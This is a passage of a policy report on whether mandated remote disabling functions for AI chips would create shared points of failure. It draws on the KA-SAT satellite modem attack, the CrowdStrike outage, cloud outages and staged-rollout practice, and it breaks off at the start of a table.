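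Even so, using CVE-2024-54085 to stop every AI data center would have been very difficult. Some servers use other firmware, and an attacker would have had to reach each operator's management network. Careful operators keep those networks off the internet, as CISA requires US agencies to do. Once owners heard about the flaw, they could also install the fix or disconnect the controllers. The flaw is good evidence that one event could take down many data centers, but much weaker evidence that one could take down all of them.

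### The argument about monoculture

Computer security experts had a similar argument about Microsoft twenty years earlier. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for a computer industry trade association, argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger to security. It warned of a "monoculture," the farming term for a field planted with a single crop. If nearly all computers run the same software, they have the same flaws, and an attack that works on one can spread to the rest in what the report called a cascade failure. *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) developed the comparison with farming, where monocultures need ever more energy and fertilizer to sustain them.

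The report was controversial, and Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @Stake after it came out. Some critics thought it blamed the wrong thing. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed with a skeptical article in The Register, which argued that the real problem was the flawed design of Microsoft's products. On this view, their wide use made the flaws worse, but a well-designed monoculture might be safe. An analyst in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* said that attackers go after whatever is popular and that the weak link is the connections between computers. By that reasoning, replacing one dominant system with three would give attackers three targets.

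The analyst's objection is true but doesn't address correlated failure. With three equally common systems, there may well be more attacks in total, but each successful one would reach only about a third of the machines. The average loss might not improve, but the chance of losing everything at once would fall a great deal. Geer's concern also went beyond Microsoft's quality. Geer told InternetNews, "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad."

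The Register's objection is stronger. A single system that experts have examined closely may have fewer flaws than several that nobody has time to check, and it is easier to repair. Geer (2005) accepted part of this in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, writing that we could either embrace monoculture, because risk can be managed consistently across identical machines, or avoid it in order to survive. Geer's example of the second choice was the laptops at security conferences. About 30% ran Apple's system and 35% ran Linux, so a cascade failure among them was very unlikely.

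In March 2006, Microsoft announced a compromise in which Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code differently from one machine to another, so that an attack written for one copy might not work on the next. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt "total vindication" but thought the underlying risk had not changed. An equivalent for AI chips would be to give different groups separate keys.

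AI chips are already something of a monoculture. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain in which NVIDIA dominates design and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing. But Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips with their own firmware, and a stolen NVIDIA key would not disable those chips. A disabling function is one more piece of common software, so by the logic of the 2003 report, the main question is whether each company's chips would have a separate one or all would share it.

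### What a mandated function would add

If every maker had to build its own disabling function, with its own keys and code, the existing divisions between fleets would remain. But a regulator might well prefer one license format and one issuing authority for all makers, because that would be simpler to run. Then NVIDIA's, AMD's and Google's chips would all depend on the same key, which they do not now. A company that bought from two makers for safety would lose much of that protection.

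The function would also be compulsory. At present, a buyer who distrusts management software can often choose another product or leave the feature off. NVIDIA makes this point when it rejects the comparison between a kill switch and a smartphone's "remote wipe", which the phone's user controls. Some of NVIDIA's own restrictions are not optional, since a customer with an unlicensed virtual GPU cannot choose to keep CUDA running. But that customer knew about the condition and could have bought something else. Under a mandate on all advanced chips, buyers would have no alternative, at least from makers that the law covered.

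The trigger would also be controlled from outside the company. Chip makers and cloud operators lose money whenever their customers' chips stop, so they have strong reasons to be careful with the controls they hold now. A government agency has other priorities, and stopping chips would be part of its job. This might make the agency more willing to act in a real emergency, which is what the function is for, but it would also make a shutdown based on bad information more likely.

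Finally, owners would lose the right to refuse or delay. This may be the most important difference, because delay protects them from bad firmware today. An owner who sees other data centers fail can postpone an update or disconnect a management network. An owner whose chips obey an outside stop command would have no such chance, unless they had already cut the connection. If the chips depend on an expiring license, even disconnected chips would stop when the license ran out.

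How much risk a remote disabling function adds depends on how much already exists. Suppose existing shared points of failure have a 0.1% chance each year of taking down every AI data center. A disabling function with the same annual chance of doing so would double the risk, while one with a 0.01% chance would raise it by a tenth. The existing risk is therefore a reason to dismiss the new one only if it is much larger. That is plausible for large partial failures, given MegaRAC's record, but less plausible for a total failure, because today's shared points of failure mostly affect only one maker or one operator.

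A mandate could also reduce some of the existing risk. The security module that CNAS proposed would block a chip from running out-of-date firmware, so fewer chips would be exposed to flaws the maker had already fixed. But forcing everyone onto the newest version would also stop cautious owners from waiting, so a faulty release would reach more chips. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often attackers exploit old firmware and how often makers ship bad updates.

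O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. If a law covered only these chips, a failure would leave phones, cars and ordinary computers running, but not the AI services they rely on.

The risk would also grow gradually if makers had to build the function into new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take about four years after development to become widespread, and until then older chips would keep working through any failure of the new system. Petrie's firmware version might reach chips already in use within a year. That would help enforcement, but it would also remove the protection of a mixed fleet, because nearly every chip could be running the same new, little-tested code at once.

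## What happened when attackers disabled devices through their own management channel?

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. They did it by getting into the management system that the modems' operator used every day. The case is a close precedent for what critics of remote disabling fear, because the attackers did not have to break into each modem or, as far as anyone has shown, steal a signing key.

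### The KA-SAT attack

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East, often to rural customers without a cable connection. The American company Viasat bought it from the French operator Eutelsat in 2021, but Skylogic, a Eutelsat subsidiary in Italy, kept running the ground network during a transition period.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to a company's internal network over the internet. The attacker then reached the "trusted management segment", a part of the network meant for administrators, and from there the segment that staff used to operate the network. From that segment, the attacker sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of home modems at the same time. The commands overwrote key data in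 the modems' flash memory, which holds a device's software when the power is off, and the modems could no longer connect to the network.

At the same time, staff were dealing with a flood of malicious traffic from several modems in Ukraine, which they had detected at 3:02 a.m. UTC and which made it difficult for other modems to stay online. When they tried to force the offending modems off the network, others took their place. Meanwhile, the number of connected modems was slowly falling. Then, over 45 minutes starting at about 4:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network and did not try to reconnect.

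Viasat gave more details in August 2023, when Mark Colaluca, its chief information security officer, spoke at the Black Hat security conference with Kristina Walter of the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, the attackers began trying to log in to a VPN in Turin on the afternoon of February 23 and got in after several failures. They then learned from management servers how many modems were online. A few hours later they reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems and used it to send out a wiper, a malicious program that destroys stored data. The attack took about half a day from the first login attempt to the mass disconnection.

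CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* adds that the attackers got in with a working credential and that Viasat still did not know how they had obtained it. Colaluca ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw, and said the company had investigated whether an insider was involved.

### Was it really a legitimate command?

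Viasat's first account puzzled security researchers, because legitimate commands don't normally destroy the device that receives them. In *AcidRain*, an analysis for the security company SentinelOne, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen thought it more plausible that the attackers had pushed out an update, script or program of their own. Their candidate was a wiper for modems and routers, which they named AcidRain. Somebody in Italy had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, on March 15, 2022.

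AcidRain is a crude program that tries a long list of names a device might use for its storage, erases whatever it finds, and restarts the device. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen suggested that its makers either did not know the modems' firmware well or wanted a tool they could reuse on other equipment.

Viasat then told journalists that the analysis was consistent with its own report. The attackers had used a legitimate management command to run AcidRain, the destructive program, so the two accounts mostly agree.

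In 2022 Viasat said it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for distributing modem software, but in The Record's account of the 2023 talk, they used the server that delivered updates. Viasat may have learned more since its statement, or the attackers may have used the server without following the normal process.

Ruben Santamarta, an independent security researcher, compared the memory of an attacked modem with that of a working one. In *VIASAT incident*, a post on his blog Reversemode, he confirmed that the attacked modem's memory had been overwritten with a destructive pattern. He also found that the modem's remote management software let the operator's server install and run any program without checking for a digital signature. He stressed that he could not show that the attackers had used this function, but it would explain how they ran AcidRain without a signing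 key. The operator could set the modems to check signatures on complete firmware updates, but that check would not have stopped a program installed another way.

Signed firmware alone would therefore not fully protect AI chips. A chip might refuse all unsigned code and still stop when an intruder sent it a valid stop command. The KA-SAT attackers had to supply their own wiper, but a chip with a kill switch would already contain a way to disable it. But a stop command need not erase anything, so its effects could be easier to undo.

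### How many devices, and for how long?

Colaluca said in 2023 that the attack took 40,000 to 45,000 of KA-SAT's 110,000 to 120,000 modems offline. Several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine, and most of the others were elsewhere in Europe.

Accounts of the attack also mention the number 30,000, usually in reference to replacement modems. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 of these to its distributors by March 30, 2022. This was fewer than the number of modems disabled, partly because some recovered through updates sent over the satellite link. Others were still waiting to be replaced, and thousands never went back into service. Enercon, a German wind turbine maker, said in April 2022 that the attack had affected around 30,000 terminals, long before Viasat gave the higher figure.

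Sources also disagree about whether the modems were repairable. Viasat's overview says that their electronics were undamaged and that a factory reset could fully restore them. But the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* quotes Viasat as saying that tens of thousands of terminals "cannot be repaired". Most likely, the reset was possible in a workshop but impractical in thousands of customers' homes. Viasat called new modems the most efficient way to restore service and mostly treated the disabled ones as unrecoverable.

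The best-documented damage outside Ukraine was to wind power. Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, according to a company statement reproduced in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. The turbines kept producing electricity in automatic mode, and grid operators could still reduce their output if necessary.

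Enercon took weeks to restore the connections. On March 22, almost four weeks after the attack, it had reconnected 677 wind farms and had 618 left, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By April 19, after nearly eight weeks, it had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines. Its technicians replaced the damaged modems or switched wind farms to mobile phone networks. Many sites had no backup connection, and Viasat had not known that a large wind power customer depended on its service.

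The turbines were fail-open, meaning they kept working when they lost contact. If they had needed regular permission over the satellite link to keep running, the same attack could have shut down more than 10 gigawatts of generating capacity.

### Who was responsible?

The European Union, the United States, Britain and other allies blamed Russia for the attack on May 10, 2022. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "almost certain" that Russia was responsible. Blinken (2022), in *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, said the United States believed that Russia wanted to disrupt Ukrainian military command during the invasion and that the damage spilled over into other countries. Ukrainian officials described a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war.

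Walter said the NSA had expected attacks on defense contractors before the invasion, but not on a satellite internet provider. Enercon was not a target, but its turbines lost contact because they shared a management channel with modems in Ukraine. Operators of AI data centers might similarly be caught up in a conflict they had no part in.

### What limited the damage

The attack reached only one partition of the KA-SAT network, the one that Skylogic ran for household customers. It did not affect Viasat's other networks worldwide, or the airlines and government users on the same satellite whose service Viasat managed directly. The satellite and its ground stations kept working, so customers could get back online by plugging in a new modem.

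But the partition did little to protect the customers inside it, because a single break-in was enough to reach them all. Santamarta told the magazine *Aerospace America* that nobody should be able to compromise an entire network from one point of access. Gregory Falco, who coauthored a Johns Hopkins study of the attack, said the break-in "wouldn't have mattered" under a "zero trust" approach, in which Viasat would have checked that every command was genuine, even one from inside the network.

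Saunders and Colaluca reported in *Defending KA-SAT*, a talk for the DEF CON security conference, that Viasat's analysts needed only 36 hours to work out that something had overwritten the modems' flash memory. The attackers then tried to obstruct the recovery by flooding Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so that modems that had dropped off the network could not rejoin. When Viasat blocked this, they targeted particular terminals. The attacks on the network continued for weeks, and Viasat eventually moved the service to new infrastructure.

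Santamarta guessed in 2022 that the flood of traffic was meant to distract Skylogic's engineers from the wiper. Viasat's later account suggests that it was meant at least partly to keep modems offline. An attacker who had stopped a fleet of AI chips could likewise try to keep them offline by flooding whatever server restarts them.

### How similar is an AI data center?

A data center would be much easier to repair than a satellite network in one respect, because its machines are in one place and its owner has technicians there. Enercon had to send crews to hundreds of wind farms. Most of Viasat's customers were households that bought their service through independent distributors, so Viasat often did not deal with them directly.

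The estimate of 140,000 smuggled AI chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion implies a price of about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 30,000 replacements would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. An owner would therefore try hard to repair chips in cases where Viasat would simply have replaced a modem. But if repair failed, the owner would be worse off than Viasat. Viasat found nearly 30,000 spare modems in five weeks, while nobody is likely to keep that many AI chips in a warehouse.

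Separate management networks give AI data centers some protection, but KA-SAT also had a management segment, and the attackers reached it through a VPN that staff needed for their work. An outside party with the power to stop chips would need a similar connection to every data center, unless it used hand-delivered licenses.

The most important difference is who controls the devices. A household with a KA-SAT modem could not refuse a command from the operator. The owner of an AI data center today controls its own devices, as Viasat did. It runs the management servers and chooses when to install new firmware, so someone who broke into NVIDIA could not simply order an H100 in another company's building to stop. A mandatory kill switch would leave the owner unable to refuse such a command, as Viasat's customers were.

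The comparison has other limits. A satellite modem's only job is to communicate, so wiping it also cut off the easiest way to repair it. An AI chip sits inside a server that staff can usually reach by some other route. The modems also appear to have been less well protected than an H100, which has secure boot. One successful attack shows that this kind of failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often a well-guarded system would fail this way.

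The attackers' method is the part of the Viasat case that applies best to AI chips. Strong encryption and signatures can show that a command came from the right server, but not that an authorized person sent it. Nothing in Viasat's account suggests that anyone had to approve a command to tens of thousands of modems before it went out.

### Hundreds of thousands of routers

In October 2023, many home and small-office routers on one American internet provider's network stopped working over 72 hours. The Hacker News (2024) put the number at more than 600,000, based on research by Black Lotus Labs, part of the network company Lumen. Black Lotus Labs revised its report, *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024), a week after publishing it. The report now refers to "hundreds of thousands" of routers and says the attack mainly hit those made by ActionTec. The provider may have taken the other models offline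 itself to contain the damage.

The researchers confirmed from internet scans that 49% of the provider's modems disappeared during the attack. The damage was worse than on KA-SAT, because customers needed new hardware. Much of the provider's territory was rural, and Black Lotus Labs feared that some people had lost access to emergency services.

This attack may not have gone through a management channel, though. Black Lotus Labs traced the outage to Chalubo, a common type of malware, but never recovered the component that destroyed the routers and doesn't know how the attackers got in. It suspects they used weak passwords or an administrative page exposed to the internet. It thinks the outage was deliberate partly because a manufacturer's faulty update would have affected more than one provider's customers. But a faulty update from the provider itself could have affected only its own customers,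 so the traces of malware are better evidence that the outage was deliberate.

The case therefore supports the claim that an attacker can permanently disable devices on this scale, but it is not a second example of what happened to KA-SAT.

### Poland's wind and solar farms

On December 29, 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, describes how they entered through combined firewall and VPN devices that were open to the internet and did not require two-factor authentication. Once inside, the attackers logged in to much of the equipment with default passwords.

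At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto the controllers that connect a farm to the grid operator, which made the controllers restart endlessly. They deleted files on some other equipment. They also restored some devices to factory settings, which had been the fix on KA-SAT, and then changed the password and network address so that repairs would take longer.

Some of the controllers could check the firmware's digital signature, but owners had to turn this feature on, and none had. Even if they had, an attacker could have bypassed it through a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed.

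The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the power system would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The attackers failed to damage some of the operators' computers because those had a different administrator password, which the attackers could not guess.

As in the KA-SAT attack, the attackers used ordinary functions, such as firmware updates and resets, from accounts that had permission to use them. But they had to get into each farm's systems instead of sending one command to every farm. Shared passwords may have given them some of the reach that Viasat's management servers gave the KA-SAT attackers in 2022. According to CERT Polska, the Polish industry often reuses the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many of them.

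A closer parallel happened on the same day at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million people. The attackers had taken control of the server that manages the plant's Windows computers. They distributed a wiper through Group Policy, the standard tool for changing settings on all such computers at once. Security software on the computers detected changes to files it had planted as bait and halted the wiper on more than 100 machines. This safeguard worked because it was separate from the management channel and did not depend on where an order came from. An AI chip with a stop function would need some equivalent, which is hard to design because a check that can block a false stop command might also let a smuggler block a real one.

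In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed an attack on another heating plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but staff responded quickly and customers did not lose heat. The attackers got in through a private mobile network that was supposed to be closed to outsiders. A configuration error let any device on the network communicate with any other, and CERT Polska found the same setup in many Polish organizations. As with the VPN in Turin, a separate network may give little protection if nobody checks its connections.

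CERT Polska attributed the December attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group.

### Stryker's company devices

A cyberattack on March 11, 2026, disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping around the world at Stryker, an American medical technology company. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attackers had used Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their employees' computers and phones, and wiped data from thousands of devices. Handala, a group with links to the Iranian state, claimed responsibility. The US Justice Department later seized four websites and said that Iran's intelligence ministry had used one of them to claim credit for a destructive attack that March.

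Official accounts support the basic method well, but the number of wiped devices rests on press reports. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm a global disruption to the company's internal Microsoft systems but do not name Intune or give a number of devices. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) told American organizations to tighten the security of their device-management systems, citing the attack and warning about the misuse of legitimate management software.

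Stryker at first said it had found no malware. By March 23, its investigators had discovered a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread by itself. Similarly, Viasat's early description of legitimate commands turned out to be true but incomplete.

The direct damage was limited to Stryker's own offices and factories. Its hospital products, including defibrillators and connected beds, ran separately and kept working. Some patients still had to wait for surgery because Stryker could not ship their personalized implants on time. The attack also hurt first-quarter earnings, although the company has since returned to full operation.

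The Stryker case matters for the argument about AI chips because the company controlled its own device-management system. NVIDIA also defends remote wipe on smartphones on the grounds that the owner controls it. Owner control does keep outsiders from having lawful power over someone else's device, but an intruder who takes over the owner's account gets the owner's powers.

CISA recommended that organizations require a second administrator to approve sensitive actions such as wiping devices. An attacker would then have to take over two accounts instead of one. This protection is much weaker if a single administrator can create new accounts or turn the rule off. CISA's advice partly addresses this by also calling for a second approval before anyone changes administrators' permissions.

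## What happened when faulty updates reached every machine at once?

Requiring a second administrator to approve changes makes it harder for an intruder to misuse a management channel, but it does little to stop a change that the company's own staff wrongly believe is safe. On July 19, 2024, such a change crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It came from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company whose Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of intrusion.

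### What CrowdStrike sent

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between releases, it sent out small files listing new patterns for the program to look for. These files contained settings, not code, and CrowdStrike did not release them in stages or let customers delay them.

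At 04:09 UTC on July 19, the company released one of these files to collect data on a possible new attack technique. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. In February, CrowdStrike had added a feature to detect attackers who abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20.

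The error did no harm for months. Every earlier file accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never had to look it up. The test files did the same, so neither the automated tests nor a stress test in March revealed the problem. The July file was the first to require a particular 21st value. When the program tried to look up that value, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

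CrowdStrike's tool for checking files before release passed this one because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 values. Nobody had tried the file on the actual program. The program also lacked a simple check to stop it from reading past the end of the list.

Falcon had also passed Microsoft's certification tests for Windows. Those tests used the settings files that existed at the time, so they could not cover one that CrowdStrike wrote months later. AI chips would have the same problem if they relied on licenses or on lists of banned serial numbers. Engineers could test the firmware thoroughly, but not with next year's list. Checking the list's signature would not help either, because a signature shows only who sent a file, and the faulty file really did come from CrowdStrike.

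### Why the repair took days

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that were offline throughout were not affected, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The rest crashed at an average rate of about 109,000 a minute.

Withdrawing the file did little for computers that already had it. Falcon starts early in the boot process to catch malware that also starts early, so an affected computer would load the bad file and crash again, usually before it could download a correction. GeekWire reported that staff had to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. Disk encryption made this harder because staff might need a separate recovery key for each computer. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes one workaround.

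Four days later, recovery was still under way because people had to fix every machine by hand, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*. By July 29, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

Data center technicians would have some advantages in a similar crash. They are on site and could do much of the repair work from a desk through the servers' management controllers, but they might still have to repeat it thousands of times.

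Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the faulty update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was still widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

The July file was only meant to gather information, but it could crash the whole machine because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one program's error can stop everything. This supports the argument by advocates of chip controls that today's fleets already carry the risk of a mass failure. But it also shows that an error in a routine file can stop a machine, and any enforcement code in a chip's firmware would run at a similarly deep level.

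### Firmware that disabled working products

Makers of cars and household devices have made similar mistakes with official updates. On November 13, 2023, the electric vehicle company Rivian sent customers the wrong version of an update, which had an incorrect security certificate. Rivian's software chief, Wassym Bensaid, told Electrek that the update stalled partway and disabled most of the infotainment system on about 3% of Rivian's consumer vehicles.

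NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists 1,463 affected vehicles. The fault counted as a safety defect because drivers could lose the controls for defrosting the windshield. Rivian at first expected the vehicles to need workshop repairs, as 404 Media reported, but it sent a corrected update two days later and had fixed every vehicle by November 19.

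In October 2025, a software update with a more dangerous fault reached Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 vehicles that may have received it. The update changed software in the module that handles the vehicle's outside communications, but it could make the separate computer controlling the hybrid engine restart while the vehicle was moving, which could cut power without warning. NHTSA had more than 200 complaints by October 14, though the manufacturer knew of no accidents or injuries. The manufacturer prevented further power losses by changing a setting on its servers while it worked on a permanent fix.

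Both companies could repair their vehicles remotely because the vehicles could still receive instructions. But in March 2025, a Samsung firmware update left some of the company's soundbars silent and unresponsive. According to heise online's *Samsung confirmed*, a later update apparently could not repair them. In September 2026, Samsung accidentally released a test update that cut the power to some of its smart refrigerators in South Korea, and owners had to throw away spoiled food. TechSpot's *Samsung confirms faulty update bricked its smart refrigerators, promises an emergency fix* says it is unclear how many failed.

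AI accelerators have had trouble with official software too. Dell's *PowerEdge* support notice warns that NVIDIA's L4, L40 and L40S data-center GPUs may drop offline while running one release of NVIDIA's driver for sharing a GPU between virtual machines. The virtual machines can crash, and the server's management controller reports that the GPU is unavailable. The owner can normally replace a driver with another version, so this fault is much milder than bricking. No publicly known firmware update appears to have disabled a whole fleet of AI chips.

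### Cloud systems that refused their own customers

Three cloud outages are closer to what a disabling function might do, because each involved a control that determines what may run or keep running.

On July 18, 2024, the day before the CrowdStrike crash, Microsoft's cloud service Azure had an outage in its Central US region. Azure's storage servers use an "allow list" of machines that may read and write data. An automated process published a list that omitted some machines, and the storage servers then refused every disk request from virtual machines running on them. Futurum Group's *Microsoft's Central US Azure Outage* explains that the list went out in batches over about an hour, but the process did not properly check whether virtual machines were failing, so it continued through the region.

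Google had a worldwide outage on June 12, 2025. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the failure was in Service Control, a system that checks whether requests to Google's cloud are within a customer's limits. Google had released new code for Service Control region by region without trouble, but only because no policy had yet made that code run. Then somebody added a policy with blank fields. The policy spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

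Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on December 5, 2025 that involved a kill switch. The company was gradually releasing a change to its systems to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool did not support the change, so staff turned the tool off using a system that updates every server within seconds.

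Staff had often used the kill switch to disable faulty security rules quickly, but never on this type of rule. They followed the normal procedure, and the switch skipped the rule as intended. Then a bug that had gone unnoticed for years made the servers look for the skipped rule's results, and they returned errors instead of websites. Cloudflare (2025) says the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of its web traffic.

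The change had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, which was quick but too late to limit the spread. Customers on Cloudflare's newer software, written in a different programming language, were unaffected because it did not have the bug. This is some evidence against monoculture.

### What limits the damage?

A staged rollout releases a change to a few devices first, and to the rest only if those keep working. Suppose a company updates a million chips in groups of 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000, then all the rest, waiting a day between groups. If the update immediately stops every chip it reaches, the company loses 1,000 chips instead of a million. The CrowdStrike file would have been easy to catch this way because it crashed computers almost immediately.

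Rarer faults are harder to catch. If the update stops one chip in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that no chip in the first group fails, and a single failure could look like an ordinary breakdown. The second group would probably have about ten failures, which somebody might notice.

CrowdStrike now releases its settings files in stages. Adam Meyers, a vice president, described the new system to a House subcommittee, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes*. After the December outage and a similar one in November 2025, Cloudflare also changed its methods, and by spring 2026 it was releasing most configuration changes gradually and reversing them automatically if something went wrong. Cloudflare says that for one of its main systems, changes go first to customers who don't pay.

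The Azure and Google outages show how staging can fail. Azure released its list in batches, but without adequate monitoring this only slowed the damage. In Google's rollout, the early regions never ran the faulty code. A disabling function would be especially prone to Google's problem because the code that stops a chip would hardly ever run. A rollout could look successful until the first real stop order, or the first list with an unusual entry.

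Another safeguard is to keep the old firmware when installing a new version. If the device fails to start with the new version, it returns to the old one without anyone having to visit it. Cloudflare applies the same idea to settings, using the last configuration that worked if a new one is unreadable. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, Falcon can now detect that a computer is crashing repeatedly and automatically move it into safe mode. This would have addressed the worst part of the 2024 outage, the need to repair each machine by hand.

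A device may be unable to return to old firmware, though, because of rollback protection or another design limit. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for its H100 and H200 servers lists a component that owners cannot downgrade to earlier firmware after installing bundle 26.07.2. The recovery mechanism can also have bugs. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for its GB200 systems reports that recovery does not work for a security component on the switches that connect the GPUs, although there is a workaround.

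A second copy of the software also doesn't help if both copies read the same bad data. Going back to an earlier version of CrowdStrike's Falcon would have failed if that version also contained the feature added in February. A device may also start normally and fail later, as the Jeeps did, after it has accepted the new software as good.

The simplest protection is to let owners choose when to update. Rivian's figures give some idea of how much this can help. If 1,463 vehicles were about 3% of the total, there were around 49,000 in all, and most escaped because their owners had not installed the update in the two hours before Rivian withdrew it. In June 2026, a bug disabled some of Philips' Hue Bridge Pro smart lighting hubs when owners installed an update manually. Philips counted fewer than 100 failures worldwide, according to *There's finally a fix for this device-killing smart home glitch*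 (Rao, 2026), and replaced the hubs for free, according to *Philips offers free replacements after update bricked smart lighting hubs* (Chen, 2026).

Owners of NVIDIA's H100 servers already have this protection, since they must download firmware themselves. However, they cannot test new firmware on a single GPU because NVIDIA requires them to update the whole tray together. CrowdStrike's customers had a choice about new versions of the program but not about the settings files, which caused the crash. Similarly, the right to delay firmware would do little good if the chip had to accept a new license or list every day.

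Some owners will not choose carefully. A year after the CrowdStrike outage, a specialist told Euronews (2025) that many companies had probably forgotten it and done little or nothing.

### Why emergencies work against staging

Staging an update takes time, and companies have reason to hurry in an emergency. If attackers are already using a flaw, each day of a gradual rollout leaves most machines exposed. CrowdStrike created its settings files to respond to new threats faster than a full release would allow. Cloudflare was also trying to protect customers from a security problem in both of its 2025 outages.

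There is often time to test an urgent fix before installing it everywhere. Although attackers were already using the MegaRAC flaw in server controllers, CISA gave US agencies three weeks to deal with it, which is plenty of time to try a fix on a few servers. Even a one-hour delay after the first 1,000 computers would have prevented nearly all of the CrowdStrike crashes.

An order to stop dangerous AI work would be harder to send out in stages. If the authority stopped one group of chips each day, the operators of the remaining chips would have time to disconnect them or finish the work. An authority that wanted to surprise operators would have to send the order to everyone at once, as CrowdStrike did with its file.

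A stop order would also be harder to monitor than an ordinary rollout. Engineers normally halt a rollout if machines stop responding, but a stop order is supposed to make machines stop responding. Engineers would need another way to tell whether the right chips had stopped, such as checking each one against a separate list, and that list could also be wrong.

An authority trying to disable a few hundred smuggled chips can act more cautiously. It could disable ten of them, wait to see whether a hospital or a lawful cloud company complains, and disable the rest if no one does. The smuggler would get some warning, but a mistake would harm very few people.

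### Errors that stop chips and errors that let them run

A disabling function that requires regular permission for chips to keep running has to work on every chip all the time, whereas a bug in an ordinary feature may affect only the customers who use it. Even without an update, a clock error or an expired certificate could stop the chips.

If a million chips each check their permission once an hour, they make about 8.8 billion checks a year. If one check in a billion failed at random and stopped a chip, only about nine chips would stop each year, which no one would notice among the ordinary breakdowns. The danger comes from an error that every chip makes in the same hour, as when every Falcon program that received the July file tried to read a value that did not exist. Testing millions of normal checks gives little evidence about such errors, because they depend on some input that the tests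 never included.

The check can also mistakenly let a chip run when it should stop. This error is usually easier to correct because the chip still works, its owner can still install software on it, and the authority can try again the next day. A chip that has wrongly stopped may be unable to receive the correction, and its owner loses the work it would have done in the meantime. Designers can make such a chip easier to repair by keeping its update system working while its computing functions are off, as Rivian's working update system allowed it to repair its vehicles remotely. But an error in the disabling code might take down the update system too.

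For export controls, it makes sense to prefer errors that let chips run, because a smuggled chip that works for one more day does little additional harm. In the kind of emergency that Petrie imagines, one more day might be enough to finish a dangerous system, and a software update could not undo that. People who want an emergency halt would therefore have to tolerate more false stops on nearly every AI chip in the world.

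## How much damage would a fleet-wide shutdown do?

The harm from a shutdown depends on how many chips stop and for how long. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If all of them stopped for an hour, the world would lose about 15 million H100-hours of work. A single data center with 100,000 H100s would lose as much if it were shut down for a little over six days.

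Those two outages would have very different effects, though. The single data center's customers could probably rent chips elsewhere. Nobody could do that in the worldwide outage, but most customers could wait an hour. The worst case is that nearly all the chips stop and stay off for weeks.

### How long would the chips stay off?

Nobody is known to have disabled a large fleet of AI chips, so these times are estimates. The precedents come from other kinds of equipment.

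| What is wrong | What fixes it | Likely time | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
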